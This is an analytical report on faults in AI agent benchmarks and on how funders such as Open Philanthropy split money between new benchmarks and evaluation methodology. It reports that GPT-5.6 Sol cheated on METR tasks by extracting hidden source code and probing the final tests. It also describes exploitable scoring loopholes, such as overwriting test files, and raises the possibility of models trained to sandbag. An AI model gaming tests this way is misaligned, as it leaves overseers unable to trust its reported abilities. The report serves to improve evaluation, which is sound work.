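Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois, with collaborators elsewhere, looked for similar faults in other tests of AI agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) says that an agent should be able to complete a benchmark task only if it has the ability being tested, and that the scoring rule should record a success only if the agent completed the task. The researchers turned these two conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven violated the first condition and seven violated the second. All ten, including Cybench, had shortcomings in how their developers reported results.

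One of the ten, τ-bench, tests agents on customer service. In its airline section, 38% of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. The scoring rule checks whether the booking records are unchanged, so an agent that returns empty replies passes all of these tasks. That agent scores 38%, while one built on GPT-4o scores 35%.

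| Benchmark | Fault | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline section | Inaction counts as refusing an impossible request | 38% for an agent that returns empty replies |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the test files | Up to 100% with no task solved |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unchecked AI grader | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
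| OSWorld, Chrome section | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show what an agent could score by exploiting each benchmark's fault. Published scores weren't necessarily wrong by that much, since an ordinary agent might have earned some of the same marks by completing the tasks properly. The KernelBench figure is closer to a measure of actual error, because Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs that an AI system had already written.

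They also used the checklist on their own CVE-Bench, a suite of attacks on websites. In one kind of attack, the agent tells a database to pause if a guess is correct, then uses the delay to check the guess. The scoring rule looked for the pause command in the database's log, whether or not the database had carried it out. An agent could therefore pass by putting the command anywhere in its request, which inflated results by 32.5 points. The group found another fault because agents kept passing one type of attack in trial runs. The agents had been connecting directly to a server that only the hacked website should have been able to reach.

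Open Philanthropy helped fund this research. Kang also had a grant from its 2023 call for benchmark proposals. The checklist draws on his group's experience building benchmark suites, so in this case, at least, work on benchmarks led to work on methodology.

### Faults in the replacement and in expert-written problems

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that other developers use SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, instead of SWE-bench Verified. It had tested SWE-bench Pro for contamination and found less of it, but it reported no comparable audit of the tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July after examining them.

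According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to each task's code then investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that had passed the filter, so there may be more broken tasks among them.

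Models can pass some of the broken tasks. The best pass rate had already reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken ones. Weak tests that accept incomplete work explain some of these passes, but the engineers listed weak tests as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. Models must have passed at least 36 tasks with a different main fault, such as an overly strict test or a misleading description.

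The models may have guessed what the tests required or may have known it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Scale AI has since released a validated version with 642 public tasks, according to the software company Morph. If those tasks come from the original 731, Scale removed only 89, far fewer than OpenAI considered broken. In that case, Scale must have repaired many of the other tasks OpenAI considered broken or disagreed with OpenAI about them.

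OpenAI blamed the faults on reusing material that programmers had written for each other, and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Such benchmarks would help with tests tied to one particular repair, but they would still need checking. FrontierMath consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, yet it had an even higher error rate.

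In May 2026, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review begun that year had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers went through the benchmark, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrections and 12 removals. Experts had made mistakes in 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest set, which was the most expensive to write. Epoch AI corrected 12 of them and removed 7.

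FrontierMath scores rose after errors in the benchmark were corrected, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts. The errors therefore mattered little for identifying the best model at mathematics. They matter more for safety thresholds, because the old scores understated every model's ability.

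### METR's time horizons

METR's software tasks, which it uses to estimate a model's time horizon, illustrate both a weakness in method and a shortage of material. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how these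 attempts are treated.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the attempts as failures assumes that Sol couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, though it probably could have solved some of them. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

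The choice of rule changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, while the confidence interval under METR's usual rule spans a factor of eight. METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. A methodology research team could test this by running the same tasks with different instructions, much as Seah and colleagues changed one setting at a time. It could also close the loopholes and measure how many of the tasks Sol then solves without cheating.

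METR was also short of long tasks. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which made its estimates for recent models noticeably more precise. But only five of the 228 take 16 hours or longer. If a model passes about half of those five, the margin of error on its success rate is roughly 44 percentage points either way, and no statistical technique can do much to narrow it with so little data.

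Long tasks cost money, though not a huge amount compared with benchmark grants. METR's old bounty offered $300 an hour. At that rate, a 16-hour task costs $4,800 and 20 of them cost $96,000, excluding the cost of checking the tasks and timing human experts on them. More tasks would narrow the confidence intervals, but they wouldn't settle how to count cheating, and if they had the same loopholes, they would lead to more cheating.

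METR judged that Sol's abilities in software and research weren't far beyond those of other leading models, and that the model didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the most independent measurement available contributed little to the decision it was meant to inform.

### From faults to funding

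These audits make a strong case for spending more on checking benchmarks. The case for spending more on methodology research is less clear, because fixing many of the faults required no new knowledge about measurement. Running an agent that does nothing would have exposed the problem in τ-bench within an afternoon. For the diagram tool, the developers could have asked two programmers to each write a repair from the description alone, then run the tests on both repairs. A second mathematician solving each FrontierMath problem from scratch would presumably have caught many of the wrong answers.

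The worst cases also provide little evidence about philanthropic spending. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified and funded the development of FrontierMath, and SWE-bench Pro came from Scale AI. None of the three was among the traced grants from Open Philanthropy's benchmark call. The companies that paid for them had plenty of money to check them, and OpenAI's 2024 screening was a serious attempt to do so.

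That attempt also suggests that money alone wouldn't have been enough in 2024. Three reviewers for each of 1,699 problems made about 5,100 reviews. The 2026 audit needed about 830 (six reviewers for each of 138 problems, not counting repeat checks) to find 82 faulty problems that the first round had missed. The later reviewers knew where to look because a strong model had kept failing those problems, which meant each was either very hard or broken.

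The auditors also had better tools. OpenAI said in July that faults had recently become easier to detect because models can now inspect tasks and tests in depth. A methodology team with a generous grant in 2024 would have had neither these tools nor the failed attempts. Some of what looks like negligence in hindsight was therefore hard to avoid, although this doesn't excuse the faults in τ-bench.

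Each benchmark grant should include a budget for checking the tasks, with part of it spent after release. If five outside experts each spend two hours on every task in a 100-task suite, at $150 an hour, the check costs $150,000, about 17% of the median grant of $870,000 from Open Philanthropy's benchmark call. The hours and the rate are guesses. Tasks that take a professional a full day would cost more each to check, but suites of such tasks can be much smaller.

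A funder could save money by concentrating an audit on the tasks that strong models fail, as OpenAI did in February. This finds overly strict tests but misses loose ones, so the reviewers should also examine a sample of successes, as METR's maintainers did. Both checks require the record of each attempt. Of the 147 faulty FrontierMath problems, 135 could be corrected, so even a late check can preserve most of what the funder paid for.

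Such a budget would mostly pay programmers, mathematicians and security experts, so it would take few people away from methodology research. It also wouldn't replace that research. Outside experts can tell a funder that a test is too strict or an answer is wrong, but not how to score a model that cheats on a task it might have solved honestly, or how well a passing score predicts that a maintainer would accept the code.

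## Publication incentives and the evidence for crowding out

Checking a benchmark's tasks mostly takes money and subject experts. Working out what its scores mean takes researchers who could spend the same years building another benchmark. According to the crowding-out argument, the rewards in AI research push them to do exactly that:

1. Benchmarks earn their makers citations, conference places and mentions in company reports.
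2. Researchers therefore propose benchmarks.
3. Funders choose from the proposals they receive.
4. Methodology research shrinks, or grows less than it otherwise would have.

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom explained in 1991 why rewarding people for measurable tasks can draw effort away from tasks that are harder to measure, as *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) recounts. A citation count is usually easier to show on a CV than a better procedure inside a government testing team. But the theory concerns people who could do either kind of work, and a benchmark grant can't divert someone from studying measurement if they would never have studied it.

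### Using a benchmark and building one

Researchers in some fields are under pressure to report benchmark scores. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with computer scientists about leaderboards. All three participants who worked on language processing said reviewers expect a comparison with the best current models. Those who studied how people use computers felt no such pressure, and neither did those in systems and privacy, where reviewers look for theoretical guarantees such as formal proofs.

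Researchers can satisfy reviewers who want benchmark results by running somebody else's benchmark, and building a new one may be a poor career move. One researcher interviewed for *More than Marketing?* (2024) said that nobody can publish without benchmark results, yet conferences will probably reject a new benchmark paper because it offers no new technique. This attitude had led some students away from benchmark work. Another participant said that colleagues underestimate how hard it is to make a dataset.

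These are a few people's impressions. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a small interview study of people who develop safety benchmarks, warns that its participants came mainly from the researchers' network and may have wanted to appear competent. Still, the complaint is the opposite of what the crowding-out argument predicts.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises work by Koch and Peterson, who partly blame benchmarks for the decline of several older approaches to AI after the deep-learning boom of around 2014. They argue that when publishing in a prestigious venue requires record accuracy, improving a proven technique is the safest choice. If they are right, benchmarks displaced other ways of building AI systems, but this would not show that benchmarks also displaced research on measurement.

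### Most benchmarks stay obscure

A successful benchmark can bring wide recognition. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) reports that AdvBench, a safety benchmark, has more than 2,600 citations even though it is still a preprint. But of the 195 safety benchmarks in the catalogue, only seven are in its "popular" tier, and 137 have code repositories it classes as stale.

The pattern is similar in research on AI models for satellite images and other geographic data. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found 401 benchmarks in 152 papers, most of which appeared in only one or two papers. The number that appeared in a single paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Where a few datasets dominate, they often come from a few powerful institutions, according to 2021 research cited in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). A typical university team therefore has little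 chance of producing a benchmark as widely used as MMLU.

Comparing famous benchmarks with ordinary methodology papers introduces survivorship bias. A fair comparison would include forgotten benchmarks and match papers by year, venue and subject. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) cautions that citation counts reflect venue, age and the size of the research community as well as a benchmark's importance. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison by comparing papers on LLM safety benchmarks with other papers in the same areas, counting citations per day since release, and excluding self-citations. However, its comparison group is non-benchmark papers in general, so it can't show how benchmark papers compare with methodology papers specifically.

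A small chance of fame might still be enough to attract researchers to benchmarks. Benchmarks may also be safer to submit. *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), from the large annual machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reports that dataset papers are less often "technically incorrect" than other papers, which may push their scores up. A methodology paper makes claims that a reviewer can refute, so it probably runs a greater risk of rejection if the two compete in the same part of the conference.

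### Submissions to NeurIPS

NeurIPS created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) reported 484 submissions in the first year. For the second year, NeurIPS (2022) reported 447, but NeurIPS (2023) gave 487. The table also includes numbers from NeurIPS (2024), and its main-track numbers for those two years come from Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2023 Statistics*.

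| Year | Submissions to the benchmark track | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Submissions to the main track | Main track's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36.0% | 9,122 | 25.6% |
| 2022 | 447 | 163 | 36.5% | 10,411 | 25.7% |
| 2023 | 987 | 322 | 32.6% | 12,343 | 26.1% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 460 | 25.3% | 15,671 | 25.8% |

Researchers turned to benchmarks on a large scale between 2022 and 2024, when submissions to the benchmark track roughly quadrupled while those to the main track grew by half. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found the same trend in a wider sample of papers. The share of benchmark papers rose from 10.07% in 2022 to 18.16% in 2025, though the 2025 data are partial.

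It is less clear that conference places caused the growth. In 2021 the benchmark track's acceptance rate was ten percentage points above the main track's, yet submissions hardly changed the following year. The surge came in 2023. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* reports a 307% increase in safety benchmarks that year and links it to the release of GPT-4 and the attention that followed. When nobody knows how to test a new kind of system, researchers have good reason to write tests regardless of the publication rewards.

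The later slowdown fits the incentive explanation better. The benchmark track's advantage in acceptance rates had gone by 2024, and its submissions rose by less than 10% in 2025, to 1,995. NeurIPS (2025) reports 21,575 submissions without dividing them by track. Even if that total includes the benchmark papers, submissions to the whole conference grew by 23%. However, the organisers introduced stricter rules on hosting and documenting datasets in 2025, which may have discouraged some people from submitting.

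Philanthropic money can't explain much of the growth. The fourteen traced grants from Open Philanthropy's benchmark call are few compared with 1,820 submissions, and the call didn't open until late in 2023.

These figures don't show that methodology research shrank. If benchmark papers took their extra share proportionally from every other kind of paper, methodology research would have lost about a tenth of its share, because non-benchmark papers fell from about 90% of the total to 82%. The number of methodology papers would still have grown if the total number of papers grew by more than 10%. The loss could have been larger if benchmarks drew mainly on people who study measurement, but checking that requires a count of methodology papers.

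The contents of the benchmark track offer a rough substitute. Vanschoren and Yeung estimate that 80% of the papers accepted in 2021 introduced a new dataset, and NeurIPS reports that 84% did in 2025. If the track accepted a quarter of submissions in 2025, about 80 papers that year had no new dataset, compared with about 35 in 2021. Some of these probably presented software tools or benchmarks built on existing data rather than methodology research. The number of methodology papers probably still grew, though it might have grown faster with fewer benchmarks.

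NeurIPS renamed the track "Evaluations & Datasets" for 2026. NeurIPS (2026) now treats evaluation as a subject of study in its own right and welcomes audits, reproductions, negative results and analyses of saturation. A submission doesn't have to introduce a dataset or beat an earlier result. Authors have to release code only if their main contribution is something reusable, such as a benchmark suite or a tool.

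The old track was always open to methodology research. About 15% of the papers accepted in 2021 covered meta-analyses, ethics and explainability, and the organisers say they set up the track partly for work on evaluation methods. But NeurIPS (2025) described it as a venue for "highly valuable machine learning datasets and benchmarks", which could reasonably have led methodologists to submit elsewhere. The organisers expect the new scope to attract work that used to go to the main track, so a rise in methodology papers in 2026 could partly reflect papers moving between tracks.

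### What would benchmark builders have done instead?

Even if prestige drew researchers to benchmarks, without it they might have built something else new, such as a model or an agent. *From Papers to Progress* (2026) says that publication, hiring and funding in software engineering all favour novelty, and that replications and syntheses face a higher bar. If AI research works the same way, removing the rewards for benchmarks wouldn't by itself lead researchers to study evaluation methods such as error bars.

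Statistics is a good test of this, because the methods are old and easy to apply. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record performance, notes that a researcher identified the need for proper statistical comparisons in 2006. Another team showed in 2019 that standard methods couldn't decide half of the comparisons it examined in language processing. Most benchmarks still omit significance tests, although adding them requires no further experiments. *Position* concludes that the obstacle is mainly institutional, because publication pressure rewards bold claims.

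*Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) found that benchmark builders in its study often knew they should clean their data and repeat their experiments, but skipped these steps because of limited time or other constraints. This is a kind of crowding out within a single project, since the rush to finish the benchmark displaces careful measurement. Funding new methods wouldn't fix this if researchers don't have time to use the ones they already know.

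### The March 2025 post

*Evals projects I'd like to see* is the most direct account of what applicants proposed. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff posted it a week before applications to the funder's next call closed on 1 April 2025. According to Coefficient Giving, that call covered benchmarks for catastrophic risks, the science of evaluation, and better access for outside testers.

The staff member wrote that many strong benchmark proposals had arrived, "which is great!", but that there was "still lots of low-hanging fruit" in access and in evaluation science, and found access the more exciting of the two. The suggestions for evaluation science included measuring how much post-training enhancements change scores, extending statistical methods to agents, hiding abilities behind passwords to test elicitation, and measuring how much more ability AI companies can draw out of a model than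 outsiders can. The staff member called current evaluations more like "model whispering" than science, and added that colleagues might not endorse the project ideas.

The post is decent evidence that the supply of strong proposals was skewed toward benchmarks. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call aimed "to fund benchmarks", but this one was open to pure methodology projects, so the earlier eligibility rule can't directly explain why benchmark proposals stood out the second time.

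The post does not establish how skewed the supply of proposals was. It contains no counts, and it is an advertisement meant to attract applications in areas where the writer wanted more. Easy gains can also remain in a field that has produced plenty of good proposals.

Displacement is a stronger claim, because it requires that some benchmark applicants would otherwise have proposed methodology projects, or that Open Philanthropy rejected good methodology proposals to fund benchmarks. The post gives no evidence of either. If anything, it suggests that money for evaluation science was available, since a funder that had run out would have been unlikely to ask for more applications a week before the deadline.

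A slower kind of crowding out is still possible. A team that spent 2024 building a benchmark suite with Open Philanthropy's money had staff, software and a track record when the 2025 call opened, while methodologists had no comparable grant to build on. If many of the strong benchmark proposals in 2025 came from earlier grantees, then the 2023 call helped produce the imbalance the staff member noticed.

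A lack of ideas is an unlikely cause. *100 concrete projects and open problems in evals*, the post introducing the shared list for newcomers, describes over 100 suggestions collected from more than 20 experts in four months. Ideas on such a list lack qualified people to lead the projects.

### What the benchmark grantees worked on

If benchmark grants diverted measurement researchers, the effect should be clearest among grantees who already worked on measurement. The Cambridge team is the best case. Open Philanthropy gave Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and Cheke a two-year grant in mid-2024, and all three co-wrote *General Scales*, which appeared in 2025, so the grant didn't end their methodology research.

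The benchmark may have slowed research on evaluation methods. If each of the three senior researchers gave it a tenth of their time for two years, they spent about seven months of one person's work on it. The tenth is a guess, and the grant may also have paid for junior researchers whom the team couldn't otherwise have hired. Losing seven months would matter in a field this small, but that time is worth much less than the whole grant.

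Hashimoto's grant at Stanford seems to have paid for methodology research, though it wasn't called that, since his group published experiments on research ideas instead of a benchmark. He had co-written the work on observational scaling laws before the grant, so he was already studying measurement and continued to do so afterwards.

There is less evidence from Princeton. Narayanan received a benchmark grant from Open Philanthropy five months before his award from Schmidt Sciences, so the grant didn't prevent him from winning money in a programme that sought proposals on evaluation methods. But that programme funded a mix of projects, and we can't tell from the award how he divided his time.

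No benchmark grant visibly pulled a researcher away from measurement in these cases. Kang's group at Illinois even moved from building hacking suites to writing a checklist for other people's benchmarks. But these are established professors with groups large enough to run several projects at once. A doctoral student or a two-person nonprofit may have to choose between building a benchmark and studying methodology, and a methodology project they gave up would leave no publication to find.

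### Other explanations for the shortage

Safety policies created an urgent demand for tests. Coefficient Giving notes that 16 AI companies signed safety commitments at the 2024 summit in Seoul, where governments also agreed to share information about evaluations through a network of AI safety institutes. Funders funded tests first because the companies needed them before their next releases. That urgency is a weaker reason to neglect methodology for long, because an inaccurate test defeats the purpose of the commitments.

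Because benchmarks saturate, new ones are a recurring expense, and their share of spending rises even if nobody prefers them to research on methods. New suites don't automatically replace old ones. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling* found that use of MATH, MMLU and GSM8K had risen sharply since 2023, and *Position* cites a finding that researchers keep ranking models on saturated benchmarks.

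There may also be few people able to do good methodology research. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* calls evaluations "an unusually easy type of research to get started with", although doing them well is hard and the quality is likely to vary enormously. If starting a benchmark is easy, newcomers can submit many benchmark proposals without any methodologists switching to benchmark work. METR's difficulty in hiring researchers also suggests a shortage. If methodologists are scarce, more grant money would achieve little until somebody had trained more of them.

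Methodology research can also be much cheaper than building benchmarks, so comparing spending understates how much of it funders support. If a typical benchmark costs $870,000 and a statistical study costs $100,000, a funder that supports equal numbers of each spends only about 10% of its money on methods. The $100,000 figure is illustrative, and DARPA's programme shows that some methodology projects cost millions.

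Elicitation research faces a further obstacle. In a comment on the March 2025 post, a reader worried that research on post-training enhancements could help developers build more capable models. The person who replied, apparently the post's writer, doubted that outsiders would speed this up much, but accepted that it might make sense to keep their methods private. Open Philanthropy had excluded work on better agent designs from its 2023 calls, perhaps for the same reason. This worry could reduce funding for elicitation research even if nobody were building benchmarks.

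### The records that would decide it

Published grants show only what a funder accepted. Separating these explanations would require the rejected applications, along with the reviewers' ratings, the sums requested and the reasons for each decision.

| Explanation | What the funder's files should contain |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks took the money | Highly rated methodology proposals that the funder rejected for lack of budget, while it paid for weaker benchmarks |
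| Benchmarks took the people | Applicants with training in measurement who considered a methodology project and proposed a benchmark instead |
| Too few methodologists | Few good methodology proposals, most of them funded |
| Urgent demand for tests | Extra money for benchmarks that the funder would not have spent on methods |
| Methodology research is cheap | A much larger share of approved projects than of approved money |
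| Worry about speeding up AI | Good elicitation proposals that the funder rejected as too risky |

Files from the 2023 benchmark call would be of limited use, because methodologists had good reason not to apply. Files from the 2025 call are more promising because its first stage was an expression of interest that took an hour or less to write, so they should include many ideas that never became full proposals. Open Philanthropy could publish counts and average ratings for each type of project without naming anyone.

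The files could also help show whether benchmark grants draw researchers away from methodology. Some benchmark teams must have narrowly missed a grant, and others narrowly received one. These two groups should be similar in most respects other than the money, so if the funded teams published less methodology research over the next two or three years, the grants probably diverted them. With so few awards the comparison would be imprecise, so it would help to ask the applicants what they had planned to do if they were turned down.

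## What funders changed from 2025 on

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a call for proposals that gave methodology research its own heading and placed methodological conditions on new benchmarks. Comparing its grants before and after that date can show whether the mix of projects changed, but not whether the new rules caused any change. In the same period, models became more capable, METR and RAND had new money for in-house work, and methodologists had new benchmark suites to study, including some that Open Philanthropy had paid for.

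The line between the old funding and the new is also blurred. Open Philanthropy made a $265,000 grant through its 2023 benchmark call in April 2025, nine months after the call closed, according to Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*. It had also probably begun to fund pure methodology research through a different programme before the new call opened.

### A heading for methods

Open Philanthropy offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant, compared with $300,000 to $3 million in 2023. Anyone could apply, according to its announcement of the call, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*. The lower minimum made room for smaller studies, but Aitchison and Ivanova's request for $32,000 of computing would still have been far below it.

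The three funding areas were benchmarks for catastrophic risks, the science of evaluation, and access for outside testers. New benchmarks had to test agents on abilities that matter for a specific route to catastrophe, such as hacking, automating AI research or undermining human oversight, but methodology researchers could study any ability, as long as the findings might carry over to dangerous ones. For example, a statistician could test a method on school mathematics before anyone applied it to week-long hacking tasks.

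Many of the open questions in Coefficient Giving's call concern elicitation. One is when testers should re-examine a model already on the market because prompts, tools or scaffolds have improved. Suppose a model scores 35% on a dangerous task, the safety threshold is 50%, and new public tools add 5 points every three months. The model would reach the threshold nine months after it passed the test, without further training. Testers need to know that rate of improvement to set a sensible retesting date, and a single benchmark score doesn't provide it.

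Other questions include how to measure the human effort that goes into a good prompt, and whether a developer could secretly train a model to do badly on a test for dangerous abilities. In 2023 Open Philanthropy had excluded work on better agent designs for existing benchmarks, but now it invited researchers to measure how much such designs help.

A grant under Open Philanthropy's methods heading might not mainly produce methodology research. The heading also covered uncontaminated versions of leading benchmarks, similar to GSM1k, and a project like that mostly produces new questions. Open Philanthropy also listed some methodological work under access and infrastructure, namely guidance on statistics and on reporting test conditions.

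### Conditions on new benchmarks

Open Philanthropy also told benchmark builders to meet four methodological conditions:

- **Validity.** Scores had to reflect real-world performance, and builders had to justify any task that didn't resemble professional work.
- **Private test items.** Builders should hold back a representative set of items and measure how scores on it differ from scores on the public set.
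- **Documented test conditions.** Reports should identify the base model, scaffold, prompts and any other post-training enhancements.
- **Statistical practice.** Builders should follow the best scientific practice in running tests and reporting results. The funder pointed to Miller's guide and expected that much more work on this was necessary.

Validity had also been a priority in 2023, but the funder now wanted tests that could "rule in" a danger as well as rule it out. If a model fails an easy hacking test, it probably can't carry out a serious attack. Ruling out the danger this way depends heavily on elicitation, because the model may have failed only because the testers didn't try hard enough. To rule the danger in, success on the test must be strong evidence that the model could cause serious harm. That depends more on validity, since the model may have succeeded through a shortcut.

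The condition on private items is hard to satisfy usefully when the tasks are long. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks that would probably take world-class experts days, and few builders can write hundreds of those. Suppose a suite has 20 public tasks and 20 private ones, and a model passes half of each. The margin of error on the gap between the two scores is

1.96 × √(0.25/20 + 0.25/20) ≈ 0.31

or 31 percentage points either way. The largest drops that Zhang, Da and colleagues found on new mathematics problems were about 8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, a builder would need roughly 600 tasks in each set. Private tasks are still worth having on a small suite, since the score on them is cleaner, but comparing them with the public tasks would reveal only gross contamination.

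Open Philanthropy downgraded partial credit, a priority in 2023, to a bonus. That seems fair, since builders had no agreed method to follow, but it matters for tests of complete cyberattacks. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each of six independent stages completes 1.6% of attacks. At 90% per stage, it completes 53%. A benchmark that records only completed attacks would show almost no progress for a long time and then a steep rise.

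The funder's conditions omit some inexpensive safeguards. Builders didn't have to pay outsiders to check their benchmarks' answers and scoring rules. One of the funder's examples of challenging benchmarks was FrontierMath, and Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of its problems. Builders also didn't have to release results for each task, which methodologists need for paired comparisons.

Conditions like these cover every team that wins a benchmark grant, whereas a separate funding category for methods research only works if good researchers apply. But the cost of meeting the conditions comes out of the benchmark grants, so a count of methodology funding would miss it.

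### Tracing the awards

At least two awards came through the 2025 call. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* records $3,390,000 over three years for a benchmark suite led by Dawn Song. The suite will cover every stage of a cyberattack (the "kill chain"), from scouting a target to doing the damage. This responds to the funder's complaint that Cybench tests only a precursor of the most dangerous abilities.

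The other award funds research on evaluation methods, although its title mentions benchmarks. According to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks*, it went to Hashimoto's group for methods of measuring AI capabilities that are more robust to factors such as style and scale. Style can distort a score if, for instance, a grader prefers a long, confident answer to an equally correct short one.

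Open Philanthropy funded Hashimoto through both its 2023 benchmark call and its 2025 call, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The first grant was $880,000 over two years, and his group published experiments on research ideas. The second was $1,922,145 over two years, for work that Open Philanthropy described as developing methods. For him, at least, the new rules may have changed the label and size of the grant more than the kind of research he did.

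The Stanford award is also evidence that low costs alone don't explain why methodology research gets little money. The award is more than twice the median grant from the 2023 benchmark call. At about $960,000 a year, it comes close to the Berkeley project's $1.13 million.

Two awards are too few to give a reliable ratio. One more $3 million grant could lower methodology's share of the total to below a quarter or raise it to nearly 60%, depending on what it funded.

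Open Philanthropy also supported methodology research outside the evaluation call. It gave Daniel Kang $680,000 over two years to develop a better theoretical and empirical understanding of capability benchmarks, a grant that Good Ventures attributes to a broader call on AI governance. The grant probably came before the evaluation call, because Open Philanthropy described a February 2025 grant to Kang's university as following "our December 2024 support", according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits*. If that support was the $680,000, Open Philanthropy funded pure methodology research before it created a category for it.

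Kang's grant is also the easiest to match to published work. Open Philanthropy helped fund the checklist by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, which closely fits the grant's purpose, although Kang's hacking grants could have paid for some of it. The Berkeley grant runs until about mid-2028, so it's too early to judge that project by its publications.

| Recipient | Amount | Term | Awarded | Route | Main product |
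|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley: Dawn Song | $3,390,000 | 3 years | June 2025 | 2025 evaluation call | New suite |
| Stanford: Tatsunori Hashimoto | $1,922,145 | 2 years | No date | 2025 evaluation call | Methodology |
| Daniel Kang | $680,000 | 2 years | Probably December 2024 | AI governance call | Methodology |
| Daniel Kang | $265,000 | 2 years | April 2025 | 2023 benchmark call | New suites |
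| RAND | $10,000,000 | 3 years | September 2025 | No call named | Mixed |
| OpenMined | $10,943,400 | 2 years | After September 2023 | No call named | Access |
| University of Illinois: Daniel Kang | $615,000 | 2 years | February 2025 | AI governance call | Access |

The RAND grant supports Canary, its joint project with METR. According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, Open Philanthropy described three activities: developing advanced evaluation methods, testing systems for dangerous capabilities, and sharing the findings. If RAND divided the money equally between them, which is only a guess, methods would get $3.3 million, more than Hashimoto's and Kang's methodology grants combined.

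The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) states the project's goal of making it possible, by 2027, for any new AI system to undergo rigorous safety evaluations before release. That deadline could lead staff to prioritize running tests, but RAND's *Canary* describes the work as building the "science, methodology, and tools" for understanding risks before release, so methods are part of the plan. Canary already had funding before Open Philanthropy's grant. Of the roughly $38 million that METR announced in 2024, about $21 million was not for METR and presumably went to RAND.

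Open Philanthropy spent little on improving existing benchmarks. Its list of grants from early 2025 includes $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath and $37,000 for improvements to SecureBio's AI benchmarks. The total of $107,000 is less than the $150,000 it might cost to have outside experts check one suite of 100 tasks.

### Access cost more than methods

The largest grant in the table, $10,943,400, went to OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, for work on secure enclaves for evaluating leading models, according to Good Ventures. It funded neither a benchmark nor research on evaluation methods. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where a program can run without the machine's owner seeing the data inside. An AI company could put its model in the enclave and an outside tester could add the questions, without the tester seeing the model's weights (the numbers that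 determine how it behaves) or the company seeing the questions.

Kang's project at the University of Illinois takes a mathematical approach to the same problem. He received $615,000 to study zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. A company could use such a proof to show that an answer came from a particular model while keeping the model's weights secret. Good Ventures' *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits* mentions that both sides of an outside evaluation could use the technique to verify information.

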